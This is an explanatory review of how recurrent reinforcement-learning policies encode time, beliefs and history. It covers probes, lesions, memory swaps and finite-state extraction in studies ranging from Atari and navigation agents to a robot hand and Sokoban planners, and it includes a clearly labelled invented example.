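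The method also applies to time probes. A probe trained on the first 50 steps of each episode should still work on the next 50 if the network tracks time with activity that ramps steadily. If the network instead uses a series of units that are each active for a few steps, the probe will fail, because the units active later carried no information about time during training.

### An invented example

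The numbers in this example are invented. Two policies receive one input, the brightness x of a lamp. In ordinary episodes, the brightness rises from 1 at step 1 to 8 at step 8. The feedforward policy has a unit that doubles the brightness, and the recurrent policy has a unit that keeps half its old value and adds the brightness:

fₜ = 2xₜ

hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

The recording program adds noise of about 0.1 to each reading. Over an ordinary episode, the feedforward unit's values are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, while the recurrent unit's are 1, 2.5, 4.25, 6.13, 8.06, 10.03, 12.02 and 14.01. Neighbouring values are at least 1.5 apart, so a probe that picks the step with the nearest value is right every time for both units, on old and new episodes. A probe on the brightness alone does equally well, so these results don't show that either policy keeps track of time.

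For the matched-input test, the experimenter presents a brightness of 5 after three histories and runs each one three times:

| Brightness before the 5 | Feedforward unit | Recurrent unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10.0, 9.9, 10.1 | 8.1, 8.0, 8.2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 10.1, 10.0, 10.1 | 8.8, 8.7, 8.9 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9.9, 10.1, 9.9 | 6.6, 6.7, 6.5 |

R is about 0.9 for the feedforward unit and about 380 for the recurrent one, so only the recurrent policy shows history dependence. In ordinary episodes the lamp never sticks or dims, so a brightness of 5 always follows 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the experimenter had used only those episodes, they could not have distinguished the two policies.

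The recurrent unit's value depends on earlier inputs, but it is a poor guide to the current time step. In the second history, the lamp reaches 5 at step 7, but the probe predicts step 5 from the unit's value of 8.8. If the lamp instead stays at 5 from step 5 onwards, the unit's value rises through 8.06, 9.03, 9.52 and 9.76 towards 10. Ignoring the noise, the probe predicts steps 5, 5, 6 and 6 from these values, and it keeps predicting step 6 for as long as the lamp stays at 5. From the feedforward unit, it predicts step 5 throughout.

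## What do recurrent policies encode about time and past events?

One way to test whether a policy keeps time internally is to hold its input constant. The recurrent policy that Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* passes this test. The agent watches a video one frame at a time and has two actions. "Go" moves on to the next frame, and "Interval" does the same but also marks the current frame. In the main version of the task, the agent must mark every fourth frame, gaining 1 point for each correct mark and losing 1 for each wrong or missed one. An episode lasts 20 frames, so the highest possible score is 5.

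The frames pass through convolutional layers to an LSTM with 256 units, and a linear layer then outputs the action. A parallel network estimates value. Each training clip started at a random point in the same video, so no frame had a fixed position in the count.

On a blank video, the trained agent scored 5.00. Identical frames led to "Go" three times and "Interval" the fourth time, so the activations must have differed. This is a matched-input test within a single episode if the frame is the only input. Pednekar and colleagues mention the reward among the things the agent receives, but they describe only frames entering the network. If the reward also went in, it would show the network when each interval ended.

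### A rhythm of four steps

Pednekar and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, to the output of each LSTM unit. Most units oscillated at 0.25 cycles per step, or once every four frames. The units with the largest weights for "Interval" oscillated most strongly and peaked on the frames that the agent had to mark. The first principal component explained 56% of the variance and also repeated every four steps. The first two components together explained 86% according to the paper's text and 84% according to the values in a figure caption, but this difference doesn't affect the finding.

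A peak at 0.25 is not very surprising, because the linear layer has to favour "Interval" on every fourth step. When the input never changes, some units must supply a signal with that period. A unit that counted 0, 1, 2, 3 and then restarted would also peak at 0.25, so the Fourier transform alone can't distinguish a smooth oscillation from a counter that resets. Deverett and colleagues' recurrent agent, which counted up and then down, had to reproduce a different interval on each trial, whereas here one interval repeats throughout. Like the cycles that Li and colleagues found, a repeating signal shows the position within the current interval (2 bits) but not how many intervals have passed.

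In another version of the task, a red frame signalled when to start. The units oscillated weakly and at other frequencies before the frame appeared, then strongly at a frequency of about 0.25 afterwards. The network therefore starts this rhythm in response to an event.

Changing frames disturbed the rhythm slightly. The agent scored between 4.59 and 4.99 on other ordinary videos and 4.35 on a sequence of random frames. But new agents trained from scratch on a blank video, a single repeated frame or random frames all failed to learn. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a coherent video to learn the rhythm but can later do without one. They trained only one agent on each kind of video, for as long as the original agent, so learning without a coherent video may just be slower.

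### Units tuned to time

In neuroscience, time cells are neurons that fire at a particular moment in an interval, and ramping cells are neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls. Lin and colleagues looked for both in agents with 128 LSTM units, training 50 agents on each of two tasks. In the duration task, the agent received two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps and separated by a 20-step delay, and had to indicate which had lasted longer. In the memory task, which requires only one bit of memory and no timing, the agent received a "left" or "right" stimulus, waited 40 steps and then had to choose the opposite side.

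Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks. The number of time cells was similar, but agents trained on the duration task had more ramping cells. As in animals, time cells that peaked late in an interval had broader peaks than those that peaked early.

These labels depend on specific criteria. A ramping cell's average activity has to correlate at 0.9 or more with a straight line. For time cells, Lin and colleagues used a measure of temporal information:

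I = Σₜ p(t) λ(t) log₂(λ(t)/λ)

Here λ(t) is the unit's average activity at step t, λ is its overall average, and p(t) is the probability of being at step t. A unit with constant activity scores 0. A unit that outputs 1 at one of eight steps and 0 at the rest scores 0.375 (⅛ × 1 × log₂ 8).

A unit counted as a time cell only if its activity exceeded circularly shifted versions of itself. Averaging thousands of shifted episodes gives an almost flat curve, so any unit whose activity changes the same way in every episode passes this test, even if it only settles gradually. This explains why almost every unit in the untrained networks counted as a time cell. None of these units were ramping cells.

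Lin and colleagues suggest that agents track time in the memory task because they are also learning to estimate value. Training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward of 1 at the end of a 40-step delay is worth about 0.67 at the start (0.99⁴⁰). An accurate value estimate must therefore rise as the reward gets closer.

One test of this explanation used agents with separate LSTMs for value and policy. Many of these agents failed to learn. In those that succeeded, the value LSTM had many time cells and ramping cells, which behaved almost identically after "left" and "right". The units in the policy LSTM oscillated instead, with almost no ramping cells, and most responded in opposite ways to the two stimuli. In an agent with one shared LSTM, then, some of the time information may serve only to estimate value, and the agent needs that estimate during training but not when it acts.

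### Disabling the units

Lin and colleagues disabled units in two ways. Lesioning sets a unit to zero at every step, which also affects the other units because they normally receive its output at the next step. Silencing lets the LSTM run normally and sets the chosen units to zero only in the copy of the activations that goes to later layers.

Lesioning time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units reduced performance by similar amounts in both tasks. Silencing gave the same pattern, but it took many more silenced units to cause a drop. Much of the damage from a lesion must therefore come from its effect on the rest of the LSTM. The comparison with random units is hard to interpret because so many units counted as time or ramping cells that any random selection would include a lot of them.

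In the duration task, a probe decoded elapsed time during the stimuli equally well whether or not the agent later answered correctly. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the encoding of time is separate from the agent's judgement. For the first stimulus, however, the experiment's design guarantees this result. The hidden state starts each trial at zero, the input stays constant during the stimulus, and the weights don't change, so the tenth step of the first stimulus should produce the same activations on every trial. Errors must arise later, perhaps when the network compares the durations or when the program draws an action at random from the policy's probabilities.

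### Time cells from rotation

If a network's units start with suitable dynamics, they can form an orderly sequence of time cells before training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained a state-space model with 50 units to pick the longest of three stimuli, separated by 30-step delays. Each unit holds a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. During a delay there is no input, and each step multiplies the number by a fixed factor:

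hₜ = λhₜ₋₁

If λ has a magnitude of 1, the arrow turns by the same angle at each step and keeps its length. The researchers recorded its horizontal coordinate.

Rotation at a constant speed can produce ramping, time-cell-like activity or oscillation, depending on the starting angle and the speed. Suppose an arrow of length 1 turns by 6° per step, and a unit's activity equals the arrow's horizontal coordinate. If the arrow starts at 0°, the activity falls from 1 to −1 over 30 steps, close enough to a straight line (a correlation with time of about −0.99) that the unit counts as a ramping cell. If the arrow starts at −90°, the activity rises from 0 to 1 at step 15 and then returns to 0, like that of a time cell. If the arrow turns much faster, the activity oscillates.

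In the trained model, 21.0% of units were time cells and 61.8% were ramping cells. The criteria were similar to Lin and colleagues' and allowed a unit to count as both.

The initial values of λ came from HiPPO, a mathematical scheme for compressing a signal's history into a fixed number of values. With this starting point, the time-cell sequences were already there before training, and λ changed by only about 9% during it. With random initial values, λ changed by about 115% and no such sequence developed. Lu and colleagues compared several starting points, counting the steps of the delay at which at least one unit reached its peak:

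| Initial dynamics | Accuracy | Steps with a peak, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| HiPPO | 88.1% | about 14 |
| Approximation of HiPPO | 88.7% | about 13 |
| Leaky units that don't rotate | about 87% | about 2.5 |
| Random | about 87% | about 2.5 |

The task doesn't require time cells, since networks without a sequence of them were almost as accurate. A sequence isn't enough for high accuracy either. Evenly spaced rotation speeds spread the peaks most widely across the delay but led to poor performance.

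HiPPO's advantage was clearer when the internal dynamics could not adapt. When the researchers trained only the layers that read the state, the HiPPO network reached 50.4% accuracy and the random one 34.1%, where chance was 33.3%. They also tested networks trained with 30-step delays on longer ones. At 175 steps or more, the random network fell to chance. Retraining the readout restored some of the HiPPO network's accuracy but didn't help the random network.

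Lesions also had different effects than in Lin and colleagues' LSTMs. Removing about 20 of the fastest-rotating units did little harm, but removing the slowest ones, which include the time and ramping cells, reduced accuracy immediately.

### Counting events

A network can also count events whose timing varies. Lu and colleagues trained the same kind of model to register each lap of a track. Each lap lasted 10 to 60 steps, plus up to two pauses, and ended with a one-step landmark. The input looked the same on every lap. The model counted four laps without error, and a linear classifier could identify the current lap from the model's state.

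Later laps come later in an episode, so such a classifier might have decoded the time rather than the lap number. To rule this out, the researchers compared states from different episodes at the same time step. The lap number still correlates with how recently the last landmark appeared, because an agent that has completed more laps in the same time must have run shorter ones. But this correlation is too weak to explain the classifier's near-perfect accuracy.

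### Beliefs

The lap count records only one fact about the history. In general, a network making decisions can safely discard anything in the history that doesn't affect the belief b(s), the probability of each state s given that history.

After an action a and a new observation o′, the new belief is proportional to

P(o′ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state s′, and the first factor adjusts it according to how well s′ predicts the new observation. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update uses only the old belief, the action and the observation, so it has the same form as a recurrent network's update.

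Two histories that give the same belief also give the same probabilities for whatever follows any course of action. The best action and the expected reward are therefore the same, so a policy loses nothing by treating the histories alike. Suppose two agents in the T-Maze see the same cue, and one walks straight to the tenth cell while the other takes one step back along the way. They arrive after 10 and 12 steps with the same belief, so a network could produce the same activations for both. If the episode had a time limit, however, the state would have to include the remaining time, and the agents' beliefs would differ.

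Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information the hidden state carries about the belief and found that this information increased during training along with the reward. In the maze with a corridor of length 50, the two had a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits of this information achieved the maximum reward. Choosing the right actions takes only one bit, so the rest is probably about the position, which the networks needed to estimate values accurately.

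The pattern also held in a task with more uncertainty, in which an agent climbs a mountain using only a noisy reading of its altitude. In one version, the agent starts facing north, south, east or west and has to work out which from how the altitude changes as it moves. Reward rose sharply as the information about the belief increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the hidden state lost information about these variables and gained information about the relevant ones. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the maze.

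### Beliefs about when a reward will come

Sometimes the belief itself depends on elapsed time. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRUs with 50 units to predict reward in tasks taken from experiments on mice. The networks chose no actions. Each trial had an odour signal, and any reward followed 1.2 to 2.8 seconds (6 to 14 steps) later. In one version of the task every trial had a reward, and in the other 10% of trials had none.

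In the version with omissions, the probability that a reward is still to come falls during the wait. By the time half the rewards would normally have arrived, the probability is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and after 2.8 seconds it is zero. The input is the same at every step of the wait, so a network can track this probability only if its activations depend on the time since the odour appeared.

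The trained networks' prediction errors nearly matched those of a model that received the exact beliefs. A linear readout of the networks' activations explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs when every trial had a reward, and 67% when some trials had none. The networks were trained only to estimate value, a single number, while the belief in these tasks consists of 25 numbers.

Value estimation didn't require the full belief. Networks with only two units estimated value accurately, but the readout recovered much less of the belief from them. This is partly unavoidable, because weighted sums of two activations can't in general reproduce 25 independently varying numbers. A network may therefore encode much of the belief because it has enough units to do so.

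### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Navigation experiments show what a recurrent policy can retain over hundreds of steps. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents without vision or touch to reach a given point in simulated houses. At each step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It therefore doesn't need memory to know where it is, but it can learn about walls only by running into them.

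These agents reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in houses they had never seen, mostly by following walls. Agents without memory almost never succeeded. To measure how far back the memory needed to reach, the researchers reset the hidden state to zero at each step and recomputed it from only the last k inputs. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000. Restarting the memory mid-episode puts the network in an unfamiliar situation, which could exaggerate this figure. But agents trained with a fixed window of 256 steps also did worse than those with unlimited memory.

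The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier could detect from the hidden state, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. Using only 10 of the state's 3,072 values, it still reached 96%. A decoder trained to draw a floor plan of the free space near the agent's path included places that the agent had never visited. When the agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a parallel wall opposite, as in a corridor. Some of this must come from what the decoder had learned about houses in general.

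In another experiment, the researchers copied the agent's final hidden state into a second agent, which had to make the same journey from the same starting point. They measured efficiency by comparing each path with the shortest one and counting failures as zero. The first agent scored 62.9%. The second scored 85.0% because it took shortcuts and skipped detours. The memory was equally useful for the journey back.

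About 9 of the 22 points gained had some cause other than the memory, since the same kind of agent with an empty memory scored only about 13 points lower, which implies a score of roughly 72%. The second agent had also learned to read such memories during its own training. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden state contains information that can guide navigation, but it doesn't show how much of that information the first agent used.

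The agent's memory was selective. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded its earlier positions from its hidden state, the errors were larger for positions on loops that had led nowhere. This fits the idea of a belief, since a detour that reveals nothing useful about the rest of the route doesn't affect the best path. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, whose input already showed nearby walls, and they suspect that vision allowed simpler solutions.

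### What comes with recurrence and what training adds

Recurrence alone provides some time information, but the form of that information depends partly on training. Lin and colleagues found ramping cells only after training, and Pednekar and colleagues' agents developed rhythms that matched the target interval of two, three, four or five steps. An untrained network would match the target interval only by chance.

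Training also affects what the network encodes besides time. Lin and colleagues changed the memory task so that "left" was always the correct answer. Time and ramping cells still appeared, but information about the stimulus faded during the delay and was gone by the end. When the task required remembering the stimulus, a decoder could identify it throughout the delay.

Apparent time cells may also be tracking something else that changes. In a third version of the task, the agent could move around a triangular arena during the delay. Its units still seemed tuned to particular moments, but randomizing the location labels significantly reduced the measured information in their activity, while randomizing the time labels did not. A unit that peaked at step 20 may have responded to the place the agent usually reached by then.

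Untrained networks also provide a baseline for beliefs and maps:

| Decoded quantity | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, reward on every trial | 38% of variance | 61% of variance |
| Belief, reward on 90% of trials | 41% of variance | 67% of variance |
| Floor plan of the free space | 12.5% overlap | 32.5% overlap |

Overlap is the area that both plans mark as free, divided by the area that at least one marks as free. Random recurrent networks thus preserve some of the history in a form a decoder can read, but training makes much more of the useful part available. The random network's memory had no measurable value for navigation. When a second agent received the hidden state of an untrained agent that had been led along the same path, it did no better than with an empty memory.

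A trained readout can make an untrained network look more capable than it is. Hennig and colleagues found that random networks with suitably scaled weights could estimate value almost as well as fully trained ones when only the readout weights were trained. The time activations took to return to rest was a better indicator of whether the network itself had learned the task. A belief takes up to 14 steps to return to its resting value after an odour, and about 10 after a reward. Activations in every fully trained network also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, but the untrained networks didn't show this difference.

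## Do policies use the history they encode?

To find out whether a policy uses the history in its hidden state, an experimenter has to change that state and see whether the policy acts differently. Take a simple policy for the T-Maze. One hidden unit starts at 0, goes to 1 after the cue Up or −1 after Down, and keeps its value along the corridor. At the junction, the agent turns up if the value is positive and down if it is negative, and picks a side at random if it is 0. If the cue was Up, changing the state just before the junction has these effects:

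| Intervention | Unit's value | Agent's turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Up |
| State reset | 0 | Random |
| State from another Up episode | 1 | Up |
| State from a Down episode | −1 | Down |

The reset cuts the success rate from 100% to 50%, so the agent needs something in its hidden state, but this result doesn't show what. Swapping in the state from a Down episode cuts success to 0% because the agent goes where that episode's cue pointed. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a consistent error. Swapping states between two Up episodes is a control to check that the swap itself does no harm.

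### Resets, swapped states and removed units

In a real network, a reset also puts the policy in an unfamiliar situation, which can make it perform badly. For example, *DRAM* (2026) adds a recurrent memory to a robot policy and tests it on LIBERO-10, a set of ten manipulation tasks. The policy succeeded 99.0% of the time with its memory intact, compared with 96.0% for a baseline without this memory. Resetting the memory every 8, 32 or 128 frames cut success to about 73–76%, and resetting it every 256 frames cut it to 91.3%. The drop measures how much this policy depends on an uninterrupted memory. It doesn't show that the tasks require more than 128 frames of memory, since the baseline did well without the recurrent memory, and *DRAM* warns against interpreting the drop as a precise memory horizon.

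The policy in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) has a buffer of recent steps and a summary of older ones. Clearing the summary whenever the policy would have carried it over removed the summary's benefit on every benchmark. On a counting task and a long maze task, the policy then did much worse than a version trained without a summary. It evidently hadn't learned the buffer-only strategy that the other version used.

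The experimenters also reduced the summary's influence without clearing it, by subtracting a number β from the attention scores that control how strongly each decision draws on it. The policy kept updating the summary, but its performance fell as β increased. A linear readout could recover the counts almost perfectly from the summary, and the drop in performance showed that the decisions also depended on it.

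*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tests whether replacing a robot policy's memory changes its actions in the direction that the memory's content predicts, since almost any disturbance can change an action. Partway through a task, the experimenters replaced the policy's stored history with one from an episode that had the opposite target. They kept everything else the same, including the current input. The robot then headed for the other episode's target. As a control, they replaced the history with the current episode's own.

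The effect of a swap may not appear in the next action, because a robot that commits to a target only later can make an ambiguous movement first, even though the memory will determine where it goes. The experimenters therefore tracked the robot's behaviour beyond the next action. They also found that after a reset, the policy's normal updates stored a new reference point from whatever the robot observed next, so a reset can fill the memory with misleading information instead of leaving it empty.

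Changing only part of the hidden state makes a test more specific. Li and colleagues, for example, randomized only the route-related components of a transplanted hidden state. Removing whole units is a cruder test. Lin and colleagues found that lesioning time cells did no more harm than lesioning random units.

### Replacing the memory with a few discrete states

Another test is to replace the memory with a small set of discrete states and see whether the policy still works. If it does, those states contain all the history it needs. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) uses this approach to turn recurrent policies into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

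The main obstacle is that a hidden state is a vector of real numbers and rarely takes exactly the same value twice. Koul and colleagues pass it through a quantized bottleneck, a small network that compresses the vector, rounds each compressed value to −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstructs the original vector as well as it can. Before rounding, each value passes through the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

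which is flatter around zero than tanh. For example, φ(0.3) is about 0.08, while tanh(0.3) is about 0.29. This makes it easier for the bottleneck to learn to output 0.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train a recurrent policy, run it, and record its hidden states and the features it extracts from observations.
2. Train one bottleneck to reproduce the hidden states and another to reproduce the features.
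3. Insert both into the policy, so that its memory and its input pass through them at every step. If the score drops, retrain the policy to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the new policy and tabulate every transition between the rounded codes.
5. Minimize the machine by merging states that behave equivalently and observations that have the same effects.

The third step is the intervention, because it removes any history that the codes can't store. The last two steps only describe the resulting policy.

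Koul and colleagues first tried the method on three tasks with known memory requirements. In each task, the environment is in one of four modes, and the agent must choose the action that matches the current mode. Each observation is a number between 0 and 1. At some steps, the quarter of the range it falls in indicates the mode, and at others the number is random.

| Task | When observations reveal the mode | What the agent has to remember | Smallest machine |
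|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | At every step | Nothing | 4 states, 4 observations |
| Blind | Never, but the modes follow a fixed sequence | Its position in the sequence | 10 states, 1 observation |
| Tracker | At the first step of each mode | The mode and how long it has lasted | 10 states, 4 observations |

The researchers trained a GRU with eight units on each task and tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes. They recovered the smallest possible machine in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other case, on Tracker, the machine had 50 states and 98% accuracy.

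The number of states doesn't directly measure memory. Amnesia requires no memory, but its machine has four states because the task has four actions and each state can produce only one. A machine uses memory when its next state depends on its current one. In Amnesia, the observation alone determines the next state.

### Atari policies as machines

Koul and colleagues then applied the method to policies for six Atari games. Each policy received one frame per step and had a GRU with 32 units. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes:

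| Game | States | Observations | What determines the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3–4 | 10–12 | The current observation |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | Nothing, since it is always "Up" |
| Bowling | 24–33 | 1 | The time step |
| Breakout | 8–11 | 27–30 | Memory and observation |
| Space Invaders | 6–12 | 27–35 | Memory and observation |
| Boxing | 13–14 | 79–119 | Memory and observation |

The machines for the first three games matched the original policies' scores, and those for Boxing matched or came close. The best score for Breakout fell from 773 to 423 because the machine never pressed the button required to continue after clearing the first board. The bottlenecks had reconstructed such rare situations poorly.

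The Pong policy had about 380 states and 370 observations before minimization. The smallest version had 3 states and 10 observations and still scored 21, the maximum. Its three states correspond to the three available actions. Each observation leads to the same state regardless of the current one, so the policy needs no memory, like the one for Amnesia.

The Bowling result is stronger evidence about whether policies use the history they encode. The bottleneck gave every frame the same code, so no visual information reached the memory. The policy still got its usual score of 60 without retraining. It went through an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop. Like Pednekar and colleagues' agent on a blank video, it could produce different actions from a constant input.

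Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimization hides how a policy makes decisions, because it merges states that occur in very different situations. They instead start with the unminimized machine and look for decision points, states whose next state depends on the observation.

To find out whether a decision matters, they remove one branch at a time, starting with the least frequent. Whenever the machine would have taken that branch, it takes the most frequent one instead. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. They applied this pruning to seven Atari games and three control tasks, with two pairs of bottleneck sizes each:

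| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0–2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Breakout | 4–5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Seaquest | 18–46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34–43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060–3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 35–102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6–7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
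| Acrobot | 9–79 | 2 | −77 | −81 to −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 195–249 | 184–230 | 180–205 | 172–197 |

Pruning made all seven Atari policies open-loop without lowering their scores. Policies trained with another algorithm, R2D2, scored much higher in four of the games, and pruning made them open-loop too.

In one version of the Pong machine, a single decision point came up once per round and led to one of three loops. The frames that led to different loops looked almost identical. Danesh and colleagues found that the ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and that the choice of loop depended on this difference. Sending the machine through the same loop every time had no effect on the score. The observation therefore affected what the unpruned policy did at this point, but didn't help it win.

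### Why Pong looks both reactive and timed

Koul and colleagues say a Pong policy needs only the current observation, while Danesh and colleagues say it can ignore observations altogether. Both descriptions can fit the same network. Danesh and colleagues also got three or four states when they minimized their own Pong machines, including one that had no decision points before minimization.

Both groups used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always lead to the same frames. Suppose such a game lasts four steps:

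| Step | Screen | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Left |
| 2 | B | Right |
| 3 | C | Right |
| 4 | D | Left |

A reactive policy could go left on screens A and D and right on B and C, while a timed policy could go left at steps 1 and 4 and right at steps 2 and 3. They behave identically because screens and steps match one to one. In the notation used earlier, I(A;T|O) is zero for both, since the screen already determines the step.

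A machine with one state per step has 16 combinations of state and screen, but only four occur. Minimization can fill the other 12 table entries however makes the machine smallest. Here the smallest machine has two states, one per action, and it looks purely reactive even if the network was counting steps. A table for 380 states and 370 observations has about 140,000 entries, and a game that always unfolds the same way can fill only a small fraction of them.

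This also explains how a memoryless rule can play perfect Pong from single frames, which don't normally show where the ball is heading. If a given frame always appears at the same point in a round, it identifies the ball's direction.

The absence of decision points is just as ambiguous, since it means only that each state had one successor in the recorded games. A network that relied entirely on the screen would give the same result if each state was always followed by the same screen. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic game has an open-loop solution, and correctly add that this doesn't force a network to learn one. Success after pruning shows that the score doesn't depend on the observations, but the original network may still have used them.

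Randomized play separates the two descriptions. Suppose the game sometimes shows screen A for an extra step:

| Step | Screen | Reactive policy | Timed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Left | Left |
| 2 | A | Left | Right |
| 3 | B | Right | Right |
| 4 | C | Right | Left |

The policies now disagree at steps 2 and 4, where the timed policy acts one step too early. Random delays, random starting positions and occasional random actions all produce new combinations of time and screen. A lower score under these conditions doesn't show that a policy is timed, because a reactive policy may also fail on frames it has never received. Actions that come early by exactly the length of the delay would be much better evidence. Training on randomized games avoids unfamiliar frames, but it may produce a different policy from the one being tested.

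The control tasks had randomness from the beginning. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart from a random starting position, so no fixed list of actions would work every time. After pruning, the machine mainly alternated between a state that pushed left and one that pushed right, switching according to the pole's velocity and angle.

Danesh and colleagues also tried Atari games with randomness, but the machines were too complicated to interpret, and the state sequences from different episodes overlapped only a little. The researchers suggest that the method may be inadequate, or the policies may store many fixed action sequences and follow whichever best matches the current observation. It is therefore unclear whether policies trained on randomized Atari games are open-loop in any useful sense.

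### Resetting a robot hand's memory

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) tested whether a policy uses its memory to adapt to its surroundings. An LSTM controlled a simulated hand that had to turn a cube. The size and mass of the cube, the strength of gravity and other properties varied between training environments, and the policy could only infer them from how the cube moved.

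The researchers ran 10,000 trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took the longest, and the average time then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. In some trials, they reset the hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips. The flip after each reset took longer, and then the times fell again. Because neither the weights nor the environment had changed, the policy must have been using something in its hidden state to flip the cube faster.

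The flip after a reset was still much quicker than the first flip of a trial, and the hand almost never dropped the cube. The researchers explain that the cube starts each trial in a random position, whereas by the tenth flip the hand already has it in a good one. Part of the early improvement therefore came from the cube's position, which resetting the network doesn't change. This may also explain why resets did less damage here than in *DRAM*.

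In other trials, the researchers instead changed the physical properties and kept the hidden state. Flips slowed down again, and failures were more common than after a reset. The researchers attribute this to the policy acting on outdated information. The sudden change could also have caused some failures directly, because the hand's grip suited the old conditions.

When a random joint stopped working after the tenth flip, failures jumped and then became less common, but they remained slightly more common than for a policy that had a broken joint from the start. The policy may have had less time to learn about the fault, or its memory may have become harder to change.

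A small network could predict from the hidden state, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger than average. Its accuracy was near chance at the start of a trial. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%. The information about size increased by about 0.9 bits in the first five seconds, roughly the time of the first flip. This timing fits the idea that the policy flips the cube faster once its hidden state encodes the size, but resetting the hidden state can't confirm this because it erases all the stored information at once. A more specific test would give the policy a hidden state from a trial with a different cube size and check whether it handled the current cube as if it were that size.

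### Remembering and continuing to compute

A hidden state can also contain unfinished work on the current input. Suppose a recurrent unit calculates a square root by the rule

hₜ = (hₜ₋₁ + x/hₜ₋₁)/2

With a constant input of 9 and a starting value of 1, the unit's activations are 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001. An observer could infer the elapsed time from these activations, even though the input is the same at each step. They change because the unit is getting closer to an answer that depends only on the current input, not because it is storing a past event.

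Networks that play Sokoban do something similar on a larger scale. In this puzzle, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Because the whole board is visible, the agent doesn't need memory to know the state of the game. The networks in these studies have three recurrent layers and run through them three times per game step.

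In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the agent's hidden state to predict where it would later move and push boxes. They then made the agent stay still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The board didn't change, but the plans decoded by the probes became more accurate over the 15 extra passes through the network.

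*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six extra steps at the start improved the agent's success rate by 4.7%. Without them, the agent sometimes walked in a circle and returned to where it started without touching a box. To leave such a circle, it has to act differently on a board it has already seen, so its behaviour has to depend on history.

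To test whether the agent needed to walk in circles or only needed the extra time, Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait whenever it was about to start a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, at least the next 30 steps matched those it would have taken after the circle. Making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level also eliminated about 75% of early circles. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the agent time to compute.

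To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues edited the hidden state in levels with a short route and a long one. They added a probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. Editing the third layer this way made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

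A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examines how the network builds the plan. It identifies groups of units, with one unit per square, that become active where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. The connections between them extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which can travel back along a route and erase it. Extra steps help because longer routes take more passes to complete.

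The researchers then erased only what these path channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting them respond to the current board and the rest of the network. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other channels reduced it by 10.5%. There were only 37 of those, so the researchers also tested 37 path channels chosen at random, and the drop was still 41.3%. The network therefore depends on work from earlier steps, even though the current board contains everything needed to redo it.

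Resetting the network's state and then waiting could distinguish this computation from a memory of past events. In Sokoban, the agent should form a new plan while the board stays the same. The robot hand would have to move the cube again to relearn its properties, and the T-Maze agent could never recover its cue from what it sees at the junction.

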